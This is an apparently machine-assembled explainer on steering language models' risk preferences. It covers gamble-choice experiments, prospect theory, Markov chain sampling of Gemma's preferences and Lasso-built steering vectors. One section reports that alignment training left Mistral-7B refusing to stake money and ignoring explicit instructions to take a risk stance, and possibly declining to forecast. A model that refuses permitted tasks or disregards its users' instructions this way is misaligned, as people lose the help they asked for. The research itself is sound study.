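# Steering the risk preferences of language models with vectors built from their own choices

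## What do "risk preference" and "steering" mean for a language model?

A person offered either $50 for sure or an even chance of $100 or nothing faces two options with the same expected value, which is the average payoff weighted by probability (here 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50). The choice therefore shows only how far the person favours or avoids uncertainty, which economists and psychologists call a risk preference. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, also answer such questions, and some of them favour or avoid risk fairly consistently. Steering is a way to change this tendency. While the model runs, an experimenter adds a chosen set of numbers to its internal state and records what happens to its answers. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, derived those numbers from the model's own choices between gambles.

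### Choosing between gambles

A single offer gives only a coarse measure of risk preference. A finer measure is the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that a chooser values as highly as a given gamble. Someone who would trade an even chance of $100 for $40, but for no less, has a certainty equivalent of $40. This is below the gamble's expected value of $50, so the person is risk-averse. A chooser whose certainty equivalent equals the expected value is risk-neutral, and one whose certainty equivalent is higher is risk-seeking. The same rule applies to losses, which are counted as negative amounts. Someone who would pay up to $60 to avoid an even chance of losing $100 values that gamble at −$60. This is below its expected value of −$50, so this person is also risk-averse.

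Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, inferred certainty equivalents from choices instead of asking people to name them. Twenty-five graduate students chose between a gamble and each of seven sure amounts, then chose again with seven amounts spaced more closely around the point where their choice had switched. The median student valued a 50% chance of winning $100 at $36.

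Expected utility theory puts such a discount down to the value of money. Each outcome gets a utility, a number for how desirable it is, and the chooser takes the option with the highest probability-weighted sum of utilities:

EU(L) = Σ p_k · u(O_k)

where L is the gamble and p_k is the probability of outcome O_k. Suppose utility is the square root of the dollar amount, so that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The even chance of $100 then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is also the utility of a sure $25. A curve that flattens in this way yields risk aversion, a straight line yields neutrality, and a curve that steepens yields risk seeking. This is still "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). As a description of people it has a harder time. Stefánsson,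 in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, recounts a result by the economist Matthew Rabin: an expected-utility maximiser who at every level of wealth refuses an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100 must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum whatever. Plenty of people would turn down the small bet, and hardly anyone would turn down every version of the large one.

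Prospect theory started from what people do. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, observed that people give too little weight to outcomes that are merely probable when a certain outcome is also on offer. Their theory has people value gains and losses from a reference point, usually the status quo, and it replaces probabilities with decision weights. The 1992 version fits both parts with simple formulas. At the students' median estimates, a gain of x dollars has the value x^0.88 and a loss of the same size has the value −2.25 · x^0.88, so losses weigh a little over twice as much as gains (loss aversion). For gains, a probability p gets the weight

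w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

An even chance then gets a weight of about 0.42, and the $100 gamble is worth roughly $37, close to the median student's $36. A 5% chance gets a weight of about 0.13, which is why long shots look attractive.

Together, these pieces produce the fourfold pattern, in which people seek risk for unlikely gains and likely losses, and avoid it for likely gains and unlikely losses. *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights* (Tversky and Wakker, 1995) presents this pattern using the median cash values from the 1992 experiment.

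| Probability | Gain of $100 | Loss of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | worth $14 against an expected $5 (risk-seeking) | worth −$8 against an expected −$5 (risk-averse) |
| 95% | worth $78 against an expected $95 (risk-averse) | worth −$84 against an expected −$95 (risk-seeking) |

The pattern appears across a wide range of payoffs, so Tversky and Wakker argue that the curvature of the utility function for money cannot explain it. Twenty-two of the 25 students showed all four parts of the pattern. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) repeated the original 1979 questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries and reproduced the results on 94% of the items, though with some weakening.

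In the 1992 data, people as a group sought risk both for unlikely gains and for likely losses, but students who were unusually bold about one were hardly more likely to be bold about the other (the correlation was about 0.05). Tversky and Kahneman concluded that there is no general trait of risk aversion or risk seeking. This is awkward for anyone hoping to turn risk-taking up or down using a steering vector with a single dose, because that approach presupposes something like a general trait, at least within the model.

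Prospect theory, developed to describe human choices, only partly fits language models. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), its formulas best described the choices of eight out of nine models, partly because those models preferred the sure option when expected values were equal. But their choices mostly tracked expected value, and their loss aversion was weak and inconsistent. The multiplier on losses ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 across models, compared with 2.25 for the students in the 1992 study.

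### From a prompt to the probability of an answer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that is usually thousands long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step processes each token's vector separately. Both steps add their results to the existing vector. The running total for each token is the residual stream, and the numbers in it are activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines the residual stream at a given layer as that layer's output, which the next layer takes as its input. An edit at one layer therefore reaches every later layer.

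After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. A chatbot draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. An experimenter can read the probabilities directly instead. If the prompt labels the sure $50 "A" and the gamble "B" and asks for a letter, dividing the probability of each of those two tokens by their sum gives the model's probability of choosing each option.

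Zhu and colleagues measure the effect of steering on choices in this way. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, for answers to questionnaires as well as moves in two betting games. Probabilities measure small shifts more precisely than sampled answers do. If steering raised the probability of gambling from 60% to 65%, it would take several hundred sampled answers before and after to establish the shift with any confidence, but only one pass before and one after to read it from the probabilities. However, a shift of that size may not change the model's most likely answer.

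### Adding a vector

Steering itself is one line of arithmetic:

h' = h + c·v

Here h is the residual stream at one layer and one text position, and c is the dose. The steering vector, v, is a list of numbers the same length as h. The later layers process h' as if the model had computed it. The model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, don't change, so the effect ends when the experimenter stops adding the vector.

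The formula doesn't specify where to add the vector or how much of it to add. Zhu and colleagues tested each layer and chose the one where adding the vector shifted choices most. Kocielnik and colleagues used several adjacent middle layers because earlier work had found steering reliable there. Zhu and colleagues added the vector at every token, but one could also add it at only some tokens.

The sign of the dose sets the direction of the push, and its size sets the strength. With a vector that points towards risk, a positive dose should make the model bolder and a negative dose more cautious. Dose sizes can't be compared directly between papers that use different scales. Zhu and colleagues scale their vector to length 1 and multiply it by anything from −900 to +900. Kocielnik and colleagues measure how much the model's activations normally vary along the direction and use one standard deviation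 as their unit. Their usual dose is 1, which they chose after pilot runs because it was large enough to have a substantial effect without over-steering the model.

The remaining ingredient is v. The most common recipe came out of work that Turner and colleagues began in 2023 under the name of activation engineering. It can be very simple. To make a model's text more positive, one can record the activations on the word "Love", subtract the activations on "Hate", and add the difference back in while the model writes. Later researchers replaced the single pair with two whole sets of texts, one that shows the wanted behaviour and one that shows its opposite, and subtracted the averages:

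v = (average activation on set 1) − (average activation on set 2)

A contrastive vector is the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of examples. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, credit the method to Turner's group and to Panickssery and colleagues. Whatever the two sets share cancels out, which should leave the difference of interest. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors* illustrates the procedure with a question about patience. The model reads an offer of $10 now or $100 after a week, once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one. The difference in activations at the answer token is one sample of "impatience", and each vector averages 250 such samples. Any other difference between the sets also enters the vector, so if the risk-seeking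 examples happened to contain larger numbers, the vector would partly represent number size.

Researchers can also get steering vectors from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They train this small network on a large set of a model's activations until it can rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long learned list. Because only a few features are active on any one text, a person can read the texts that activate a feature, guess what it represents, and use its direction as a steering vector.

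A large enough push in any direction will change a model's answers, so a change in the output does not by itself show that a vector carries risk preference. The usual safeguard is a random-direction control. Kocielnik and colleagues draw eight random vectors for each model, match them in size to the vector under test, and inject them at the same layers and strengths. They count a steering effect as real only if it goes the intended way and lies more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of the random vectors.

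### Why set a risk preference, and what the word claims

Zhu and colleagues name finance and healthcare as fields where people already use language models for decisions that carry risk. A model that helps to choose investments has to weigh a steady return against a larger but uncertain one, and a model that compares treatments may have to weigh a dependable, modest benefit against a small chance of a cure. These fields motivate the work, but the tests use hypothetical gambles, ratings of risky events and generated text. Kocielnik and colleagues focus on agents, which are models that take actions on a user's behalf and have to decide how far to pursue a reward when the next step could lose what they have gained so far. They also say that a single reusable setting such as "be risk-averse" takes less work to write and audit than a separate policy for every task, though this is true only if the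 setting carries over from one task to the next.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates risk perception, the estimate of how dangerous a situation is, from risk attitude, how the model gets from that estimate to a decision. A medical model might advise against an operation because it overestimates the chance of complications or because it tolerates very little chance of them. The difference matters for steering because a vector that makes the model bolder would be a poor way to correct an overestimate.

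Economists have traditionally distrusted claims about attitudes that they cannot restate as claims about choices. Stefánsson describes a formalistic reading of expected utility theory, in which the theory is meant to represent and predict choices, regardless of what goes on in anyone's mind. In this sense, a language model can have preferences. A model that puts 90% of its probability on the sure $50 has a risk-averse preference in that choice, whether or not it experiences caution or anything else.

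Researchers dispute whether even people's choices reveal their attitudes to risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked subjects to value riskless payments described like lotteries, such as 10% of $25 for certain. He found the same apparent probability weighting and loss aversion as for real lotteries, which suggests that some of what looks like a risk preference is difficulty with the arithmetic. Banki and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, reanalysed his data and traced the result to the 75% of subjects who had made errors on the comprehension questions. Oprea replied that they had substantially overestimated the confusion. Similarly, a model that refuses a favourable gamble may be cautious or may have miscalculated the gamble's value.

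Steering requires more than the formalistic reading provides. Philosophers of economics have complained that a theory which merely represents choices cannot support the claim that someone chose an option *because* of its expected utility. An experimenter who adds a vector to change a model's choices relies on a similar causal claim, that the vector acts on activations that help produce those choices. The pattern of choices alone cannot establish this claim, which is about numbers in a network and has no bearing on experience.

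## How can a model's risk preferences be read from its choices?

An experimenter needs to know how much a model likes a wide range of gambles before looking for risk preference in its activations. Zhu and colleagues studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They fixed three outcomes, $0, $50 and $100, and estimated how strongly the model favours each possible gamble over those outcomes, from certainty of one to any mix of the three.

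### Gambles as points in a triangle

A gamble over three outcomes consists of three probabilities that add up to 1. Any two of them determine the third, so we can plot each gamble as a point in two dimensions, and the points fill a triangle. Economists call this the Marschak–Machina triangle, or the probability triangle. Its corners are the sure outcomes, its edges are the gambles with only two possible outcomes, and its centre is a one-in-three chance of each outcome.

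Suppose the horizontal axis shows p_0, the chance of getting nothing, and the vertical axis shows p_100, the chance of $100. The chance of $50 is whatever remains, and the expected value in dollars is

EV = 50 · (1 − p_0 − p_100) + 100 · p_100 = 50 + 50 · (p_100 − p_0)

Gambles with the same difference p_100 − p_0 therefore have the same expected value. One line of such gambles runs from a sure $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Every gamble on this line has an expected value of $50, but the outcome is more uncertain the closer the gamble is to the even chance. A risk-averse chooser prefers gambles closer to the sure $50, a risk-neutral chooser likes them all equally, and a risk-seeking chooser prefers gambles closer to the even chance.

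Economists have mostly used the triangle to tell theories of choice apart. An indifference curve joins gambles that a chooser likes equally. Under expected utility theory, these curves are all straight and parallel. If the utility of $0 is 0, that of $100 is 1 and that of $50 is u, their slope is u/(1 − u). For a risk-neutral chooser, u is 0.5 and the slope is 1. With a square-root utility, u is about 0.71 and the slope is about 2.4, so the chooser accepts a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of getting nothing only if the chance of $100 rises by at least 2.4 points. Under cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version of prospect theory, the curves bend and fan out.

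### The winner stays on

To fill in the triangle for Gemma, Zhu and colleagues had the model make a series of 3,000 choices between two gambles. Each prompt tells the model that it is taking part in a gambling game, describes Gamble A and Gamble B by their percentages, and asks it to answer "A" or "B" without explanation. The gamble that the model picks carries over to the next choice. A program replaces the other gamble with one drawn at random from a Dirichlet(1,1,1) distribution, under which every point of the triangle is equally likely, and then shuffles which gamble appears as A. The prompts don't include any earlier choices.

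A Markov chain is a sequence in which each state depends only on the one before it. Physicists and statisticians have long used such chains to sample from probability distributions that they cannot sample directly, a technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo. Normally a computer calculates whether each proposed state replaces the current one. In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (2007), Sanborn and Griffiths had a person decide instead.

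In their main test, Sanborn and Griffiths checked the method against a known answer. They trained 50 people to tell "fish farm" fish from "ocean" fish by height, with the farmed heights clustered around an average the experimenters had set. The subjects then repeatedly chose which of two fish came from the farm, and each chosen fish was paired with a new one, so that the choices formed a chain. Among the 40 people whose data they kept, the average heights in the chains were close to the true averages, although the heights varied more than in the training fish. They excluded the other ten people mostly because their chains started from different heights and never crossed, a sign that the chains had not settled.

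Noguchi, Sanborn and Stewart (2013), in *Non-parametric estimation of the individual's utility map*, applied the method to people's choices between gambles. "Non-parametric" means that the map can take any shape, so the experimenter doesn't have to assume a formula for utility. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, used GPT-4 in place of people, asking it which of two colour codes better matched one of six objects, such as a strawberry or a lemon. They compared the resulting colours with those that people had produced in an earlier experiment. For four of the six objects, the chain of choices came closer to the human distribution than three other methods, one of which was to ask GPT-4 directly for a colour code.

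The chain's colours were still far from the human ones, at distances of 0.81 to 0.98 on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. Even a close match to people would not show that the chain represented GPT-4 accurately. The fish experiment could compare the chain with what its subjects had learned, but the colour study had no independent record of GPT-4's own idea of a strawberry.

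### Why the visits measure preference

The claim behind the method is that the chain spends more time at gambles the model likes better, in exact proportion to how much better it likes them. Write π(z) for the share of time the chain should spend at gamble z. Write q(z'|z) for the probability that z' comes up as the challenger while z is in play, and A(z', z) for the probability that z' then wins. The chain keeps to the shares π if, for every pair of gambles,

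π(z) · q(z'|z) · A(z', z) = π(z') · q(z|z') · A(z, z')

This condition is called detailed balance. The left side is how often the chain moves from z to z', and the right side is how often it moves back. When the two are equal for every pair, each gamble's share stays constant. If the chain can also reach any gamble from any other, it will settle into these shares wherever it started.

Uniform challengers simplify the condition. Every gamble is equally likely to come up whichever one is in play, so the two q terms are equal and cancel:

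π(z) · A(z', z) = π(z') · A(z, z')

It remains to find a rule for A that satisfies this. One that does is the Barker rule, which comes from a 1965 physics paper:

A(z', z) = π(z') / (π(z) + π(z'))

Substituting it makes both sides equal to π(z) · π(z') / (π(z) + π(z')).

Suppose a model prefers gamble z' to gamble z by 3 to 1. When the chain is at z and z' is the alternative, the model chooses z' with probability 3/(1 + 3), or 75%. When the chain is at z' and z is the alternative, the model chooses z 25% of the time. Suppose also that the chain has spent 1,000 trials at z and 3,000 at z', with the other gamble as the alternative every time. Then it has moved from z to z' 750 times (75% of 1,000) and from z' to z 750 times (25% of 3,000). The two numbers are equal only when the chain visits z' three times as often as z. Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010), in *Uncovering mental representations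 with Markov chain Monte Carlo*, motivate detailed balance in the same way, as a match between the ratio of visits and the ratio of probabilities.

Researchers usually know π, at least up to a constant, and use the rule to decide each contest, but here π is unknown and the model decides. If the model's choices follow the Barker rule for some set of preferences, counting the visits recovers those preferences. Zhu and colleagues smoothed the counts into a continuous surface over the triangle, and this surface is Gemma's behavioural representation of risk.

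### What the choices have to be like

That argument depends on the assumption that Gemma's choices follow the Barker rule. In psychology the rule is known as Luce's choice rule, and it describes many human choices between two options fairly well. Some methods for training language models on human preferences use a closely related model, the Bradley–Terry model. Zhu and colleagues cite both resemblances as reasons the rule suits a language model. These resemblances make the assumption reasonable, but they are not evidence that it is true of Gemma.

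Under this rule, a model that prefers gamble X to Y by 3 to 1, and Y to Z by 2 to 1, must prefer X to Z by 6 to 1, choosing X about 86% of the time. A model could easily break the rule, for instance by comparing only the chances of $100 in some pairs and only the chances of $0 in others. The chain would still produce a map, because any series of choices does, but the heights would no longer represent preferences that hold across pairs. With an open model, an experimenter can test the rule directly by reading the probabilities of "A" and "B" for each pair in a set of three gambles.

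Choices can also be too decisive. Sanborn and colleagues allow for this by raising each preference to a power γ:

A(z', z) = π(z')^γ / (π(z)^γ + π(z')^γ)

When γ is 1, this is the Barker rule. When γ is 2, a preference of 3 to 1 leads to choices in a ratio of 9 to 1, and the chain samples in proportion to π squared instead of π. This keeps the peaks in the same places and the gambles in the same order, but exaggerates the differences in height.

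In the extreme case where a model always picks the better gamble, the chain moves only to better gambles. After 3,000 random challengers, it holds the best gamble so far, presumably one close to a sure $100, and has switched only seven or eight times on average. A map built from those visits would have one spike and almost no information about the other gambles.

The sampling temperature, which controls how far a chatbot sticks to its most probable words, matters for the same reason. Halving it from 1 squares the odds between two answers, which is the same as setting γ to 2. Zhu and colleagues kept it at 1, where the model answers in proportion to its own probabilities. That avoids any sharpening from outside, but a model may already give 95% of its probability to a gamble that is barely better. We can't tell from choices alone whether a preference is strong or is weak but strictly applied.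 The order of the gambles is therefore safer to interpret than their heights, but Zhu and colleagues later match the heights with activations.

A preference for a position distorts the results differently. If a model always answered "A" and the gambles weren't shuffled, the chain would either never move or accept every challenger, depending on which gamble the program listed first. With shuffling, each gamble would win half its contests and the map would come out flat. A weaker bias partly flattens the map. If a model answers "A" regardless on 40% of trials and otherwise follows a preference of 3 to 1, the better gamble wins 65% of the time, which looks like a preference of less than 2 to 1. Shuffling therefore prevents the bias from favouring particular gambles, but the bias still makes the preference look weaker than it is.

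Even a model that follows the rule perfectly yields only a sample. The first visits depend on the arbitrary starting gamble, so Sanborn and colleagues advise discarding them. Consecutive visits also resemble each other, so 3,000 choices carry less information than 3,000 independent draws. In the colour study, Zhu and colleagues ran four chains and checked whether they agreed. Chains of two-way choices took longer to agree than chains in which GPT-4 filled in one missing number of a colour code. The Gemma map rests on a single chain, but that chain has the advantage that any challenger can come from anywhere in the triangle. Most challengers in the earlier studies were small variations on the current state. When Sanborn and colleagues studied people's idea of an apple, the chains mixed badly, perhaps because they seldom crossed from red apples to green ones.

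### Asking for a price instead

For comparison, Zhu and colleagues used the older certainty-equivalent method on the same gambles. In each prompt, they gave the model $100 of starting capital, described one gamble, and asked for the most it would pay to take part, as a single number without reasoning. They then rescaled the prices over all the gambles to form a second map of the triangle.

This method takes one question per gamble and needs no assumption about how choices vary at random. But the question differs slightly from the definition of a certainty equivalent, because a buyer can end up with less than the starting capital. Suppose someone values each dollar equally, doesn't distort probabilities, and gives losses 2.25 times the weight of gains, as the median student did in 1992. This person would consider an even chance of $100 as good as a sure $50, but would pay no more than about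 $31 for it, since at that price a gain of $69 just offsets a loss of $31 that counts 2.25 times. A low price can therefore reflect dislike of losing money as well as dislike of uncertainty. Psychologists have also known for decades that people will choose one gamble of a pair and then put a higher price on the other.

The two methods gave clearly different maps of the same model. The map from choices showed finer gradations than the coarse map from prices, and Zhu and colleagues describe it as more nuanced. The finer detail may mean a better measurement, but some of it could come from chance variation in a single chain, and neither map can be checked against a known answer. Since both methods use the same gambles, the difference must come from the question or from how the answers were turned into a map.

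### What Gemma's map looks like

Zhu and colleagues compared the map from choices with the maps that expected utility theory and cumulative prospect theory predict, and found that neither theory captured its shape. This is one of the more reliable uses of the map, because overly decisive choices change the heights but not the contours. Raising every height to the same power leaves equal heights equal, so γ is unlikely to explain contours that are neither parallel lines nor the fan of prospect theory.

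The comparison was only of overall appearance, though, and the picture of prospect theory used fixed parameters, including the 0.88 that described the curvature of the students' values. Parameters fitted to Gemma might give a closer match. Other models seem to behave differently, since the study of nine models in the previous section found that prospect theory's formulas best described eight of them. Gemma's result means that no single number for "degree of risk aversion" would summarise its map well.

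A high point on the map marks a gamble that the model tends to choose, but that gamble isn't necessarily risky. If both gambles in a pair are drawn at random, then in two pairs out of three, one gamble has both the higher chance of $100 and the lower chance of nothing. Anyone who likes money will pick that one, whatever their attitude to risk. So if the model understands the game, much of the difference in height across the map must come from some gambles paying more than others. Risk preference in the strict sense shows up only in how the height changes along lines of equal expected value.

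### Is there a stable trait to measure?

A map of one model's choices in one task would be of limited use if the same model were bold in the next. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, looked for consistency across 50 language models, open and proprietary. They put five questions to each model 100 times:

- which label fits it best: risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving;
- how willing it is to take risks, from 0 to 10;
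- how much of $10 it would stake on a bet with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much;
- which of six even-chance gambles it would take, from a sure $28 to a choice between $2 and $70;
- how much it would put into a stock fund, and how much into Treasury bonds, given the average return and variability of each.

The bet earns about 16 cents per dollar on average, so a risk-neutral chooser would stake everything. The riskiest of the six gambles has the same expected value as the second riskiest, $36, so only a chooser who likes risk for its own sake has a reason to take it.

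The models' average willingness to take risks varied widely, from 0 for Baichuan2-7B-Chat to 8.11 for Zephyr-7B-Beta. Some models answered that they were risk-averse more than 70% of the time. Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from the same family as the one Zhu and colleagues mapped, staked little or nothing on the bet.

To test whether the models' ranking was stable, Ouyang and colleagues multiplied the sums of money by 10 and by 100 and ranked the models again. In the stock fund task, the original ranking explained 73% of the variation in the new ranking at ten times the stakes and 95% at a hundred times. In the bet and the six gambles, it explained between 45% and 64%. Models that took more risk than others therefore tended to do so at higher stakes too, though the ranking changed a fair amount outside the stock fund task.

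Agreement between tasks was looser. In every task, models that called themselves risk-loving took significantly more risk than models that called themselves risk-averse. But the self-declared risk lovers differed clearly from risk-neutral models only in the bet, and the self-declared risk-averse models did so only in the six gambles and the stock fund. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that each model has a stable "risk persona", but their data support a weaker claim, that models differ in a general tendency that explains part of their choices in any one task. None of the tasks offers a choice between losses alone, where people's attitudes to risk tend to reverse, and Gemma's triangle covers only gains.

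### Training for good behaviour makes models cautious

The tendency is also easy to change. Ouyang and colleagues gave five models a small amount of what developers call alignment training, using 178 example dialogues that reward harmless, helpful and honest answers. None of the dialogues was meant to teach anything about money. The tendency changed most in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which started with the fewest ethical constraints.

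| Task (Mistral-7B-Instruct) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks, 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Dollars staked out of 10 | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Gamble chosen, 1 (safest) to 6 (riskiest) | 4.05 | 2 |
| Share put into the stock fund, 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 3.49 |

Across the five models, a 10% rise in the score on ethical questions was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in risk-taking, depending on the task. GPT-4o, which already scored above 90% on those questions, hardly changed. Ouyang and colleagues interpret this as a causal effect of ethics on risk aversion. The training clearly caused the change, but with so few models it is harder to tell which part of the training was responsible. Mistral's score on a sentiment test also fell, from 70% to 17%. A model that has become more pessimistic may turn down a bet because it rates a loss as more likely, rather than because it tolerates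 less risk.

A test on company forecasts is similarly ambiguous. Ouyang and colleagues asked the original and retrained versions of Mistral to predict, from transcripts of investor calls, whether large American companies would raise or cut their capital spending. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average prediction fell from 0.124 to 0.001 after the full training. They interpret this drop as excessive caution. But the scoring gave 0 both to "no change" and to "no information is provided", so a model that declined to forecast more often would have produced the same drop.

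Repeating one question a hundred times measures only the randomness of a model's answers, not how much its risk-taking depends on the wording of the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of wording when they instruct the models to adopt a risk attitude. The original Mistral staked an average of $8.16 when told to be risk-loving, $7.16 when told to be risk-neutral and $1.78 when told to be risk-averse. The version trained only for harmlessness varied even more, from $9.00 to $0.10. After the full training, the model staked nothing in all three cases, and in the stock fund task it invested slightly less when told to be neutral than when told to be averse. This behavior is stable, but it looks more like a failure to respond to the instruction than a firm preference.

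Zhu and colleagues describe a model's preferences as a probability distribution partly because small changes in phrasing can alter its answer to the same risky decision. But their chain varies only the gambles and their order. The wording around the gambles stays the same for all 3,000 choices, so Gemma's map averages out the effect of position but not of phrasing.

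## How are choices and internal activations combined into a steering vector?

Zhu and colleagues used Gemma's 3,000 choices to give each gamble on the map a height representing how strongly the model favours it. They then looked for activations that rise and fall with that height across gambles, and turned them into a vector that an experimenter can add back to the model. They call this step self-alignment.

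The word "alignment" has at least three meanings in this field. In self-alignment, a researcher matches a model's behaviour to the same model's activations, without using data from people. Cognitive scientists use the word for a match between a model's internal representations and human ones. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, for example, identifies the neurons responsible for concepts such as "cat" and finds that their activation patterns resemble human representations, inferred from behaviour, about as closely as different people's representations resemble each other. In AI safety, alignment usually means getting systems to act in line with human values. Ouyang and colleagues found that training for this purpose made Mistral more cautious.

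Self-alignment can succeed without either of the other two kinds of alignment. A model's choices may match its activations perfectly while expressing preferences that no person shares, and the resulting vector can increase a model's risk-taking as easily as reduce it.

### From gambles to a vector

The procedure starts from the gambles in the chain and their heights on the smoothed map.

1. Describe one gamble to Gemma, without an alternative, and ask for a single word that expresses how much it appeals.
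2. Record the residual stream at each layer while the model processes this prompt. In Gemma-2-9B, that is 3,584 numbers per token at each layer.
3. For each layer, regress the heights on the activations across all the gambles, using a method called Lasso with a penalty of 10.
4. Take the regression coefficients, one per activation coordinate, as that layer's steering vector.
5. Divide the vector by its Euclidean length, so that its length is 1.
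6. Multiply it by the dose and add it to the residual stream at every token position while the model answers a new prompt.

The calculation does not use the word that Gemma answers with. The question is only there to make the model process the gamble as something to evaluate while the experimenter records its activations. Once the choices had been collected, Zhu and colleagues needed about two hours on one graphics processor to compute the vectors, compared with about 50 hours to test them on the 9B model.

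The heights come from comparisons between two gambles, but the activations come from gambles shown alone. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, two models rated how it would feel to win or lose various sums. When each sum had its own prompt, even small sums got strong ratings, and larger sums got only slightly stronger ones. When all the sums appeared in one prompt, the ratings became almost proportional to the amounts. The models were rating outcomes, not gambles, but the activations for a gamble shown alone could similarly differ from those that produce a choice. The regression would then still find a direction that tracks the heights, but the model might not rely on that direction when it chooses.

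### How Lasso chooses the coefficients

A linear regression predicts the height y of a gamble from its activations x_1, x_2 and so on:

ŷ = b + β_1·x_1 + β_2·x_2 + …

Each choice in the chain introduces one new gamble, so there are about 3,000 gambles for 3,584 coefficients. With more coefficients than data points, ordinary regression generally has infinitely many perfect solutions, and all of them fit the chance variation in the choices as faithfully as the preferences. Lasso narrows these down by charging for coefficients. In its usual form, it minimises

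(1/2n) · Σ (y_i − ŷ_i)² + λ · Σ |β_j|

The first term measures the prediction error over the n gambles. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values multiplied by λ, a number the researcher sets. A coordinate gets a nonzero coefficient only if it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. Most coordinates usually don't, so the result is a short list of coordinates and their coefficients.

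Suppose a model had only two activation coordinates and we had measured four gambles.

| Gamble | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% $100, 50% $50 | 1 | −1 | 11 |
| 75% $100, 25% $0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 50% $50, 50% $0 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| 25% $100, 75% $0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The average height is 6, and the formula 6 + 4·x_1 − 1·x_2 reproduces all four heights exactly, so ordinary regression would return the coefficients (4, −1). With λ set to 2, these coefficients have zero error but a penalty of 2 × (4 + 1) = 10. The coefficients (2, 0) predict heights of 8, 8, 4 and 4, which gives an error term of 2.5 and a penalty of 4. Their total of 6.5 is the lowest possible, so Lasso returns (2, 0). Dividing (2, 0) by its length gives the steering vector (1, 0). Injecting this vector at a dose of 3 adds 3 to the first coordinate at every token and leaves the second unchanged.

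The second coordinate was also related to height. In both pairs of gambles with the same first coordinate, the gamble with the higher second coordinate had the lower height. Lasso dropped the second coordinate because its effect was small compared with the penalty.

How strict a penalty of 10 is, the value used for Gemma, depends on the scale of the data. Multiplying every height by ten has the same effect on the vector's direction as dividing the penalty by ten. Coordinates with large values are also penalized less, because they need only small coefficients to change the prediction. The scale of activations differs greatly between models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured an average variance per coordinate of about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a newer Gemma model. Unless a researcher first rescales the activations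 to a common spread, a penalty tuned to one model may eliminate every coordinate in another and almost none in a third. The same could happen between layers of a single model.

### Two vectors for comparison

Zhu and colleagues built two more vectors to compare with the one from choices. The first replaces the heights with Gemma's stated willingness to pay for the same gambles, the paper's version of the certainty equivalent. The activations, regression and penalty stay the same, so any difference between this vector and the one from choices must come from the behavioural scores.

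The second is a contrastive vector built from Gemma's activations on single words, 20 associated with risk, such as "gamble", "danger" and "volatility", and 19 associated with safety, such as "certainty", "shelter" and "prudence".

The risk list includes "loss" and the safety list includes "gain". Economists use "risk" to mean uncertainty, so a gain can be as risky as a loss, and the gambles in the triangle involve only gains. This pair therefore adds a difference between good and bad outcomes to a vector meant to represent uncertainty. Many of the other risk words, including "threat", "hazard", "peril" and "accident", also refer to harm. Very few words on either list, such as "daring", "caution" and "prudence", describe a chooser's attitude. The vector may therefore represent danger as a subject, and a model steered towards it could well become more careful.

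Word lists are also a weak version of the contrastive method. The impatience vector described earlier compared two answers to the same question, with everything else held constant. An equivalent for risk would present one gamble many times, filling in the risky answer half the time and the safe answer the other half. The vector from choices also differs from the vector from words in both data and formula, since it is computed from gambles by regression rather than from words by subtraction. If it steers better, either difference could be the cause. Subtracting Gemma's average activations on its least favoured gambles from those on its most favoured would separate these explanations, because the resulting vector would use the behavioural data with the simpler formula.

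### Where the two behavioural vectors agree

Zhu and colleagues correlated the coefficients of the vector from choices with those of the vector from prices at four of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers. The correlation was −0.63 at layer 1, 0.04 at layer 10, 0.48 at layer 25 and 0.64 at layer 41. They interpret the rise as growing convergence at deeper layers.

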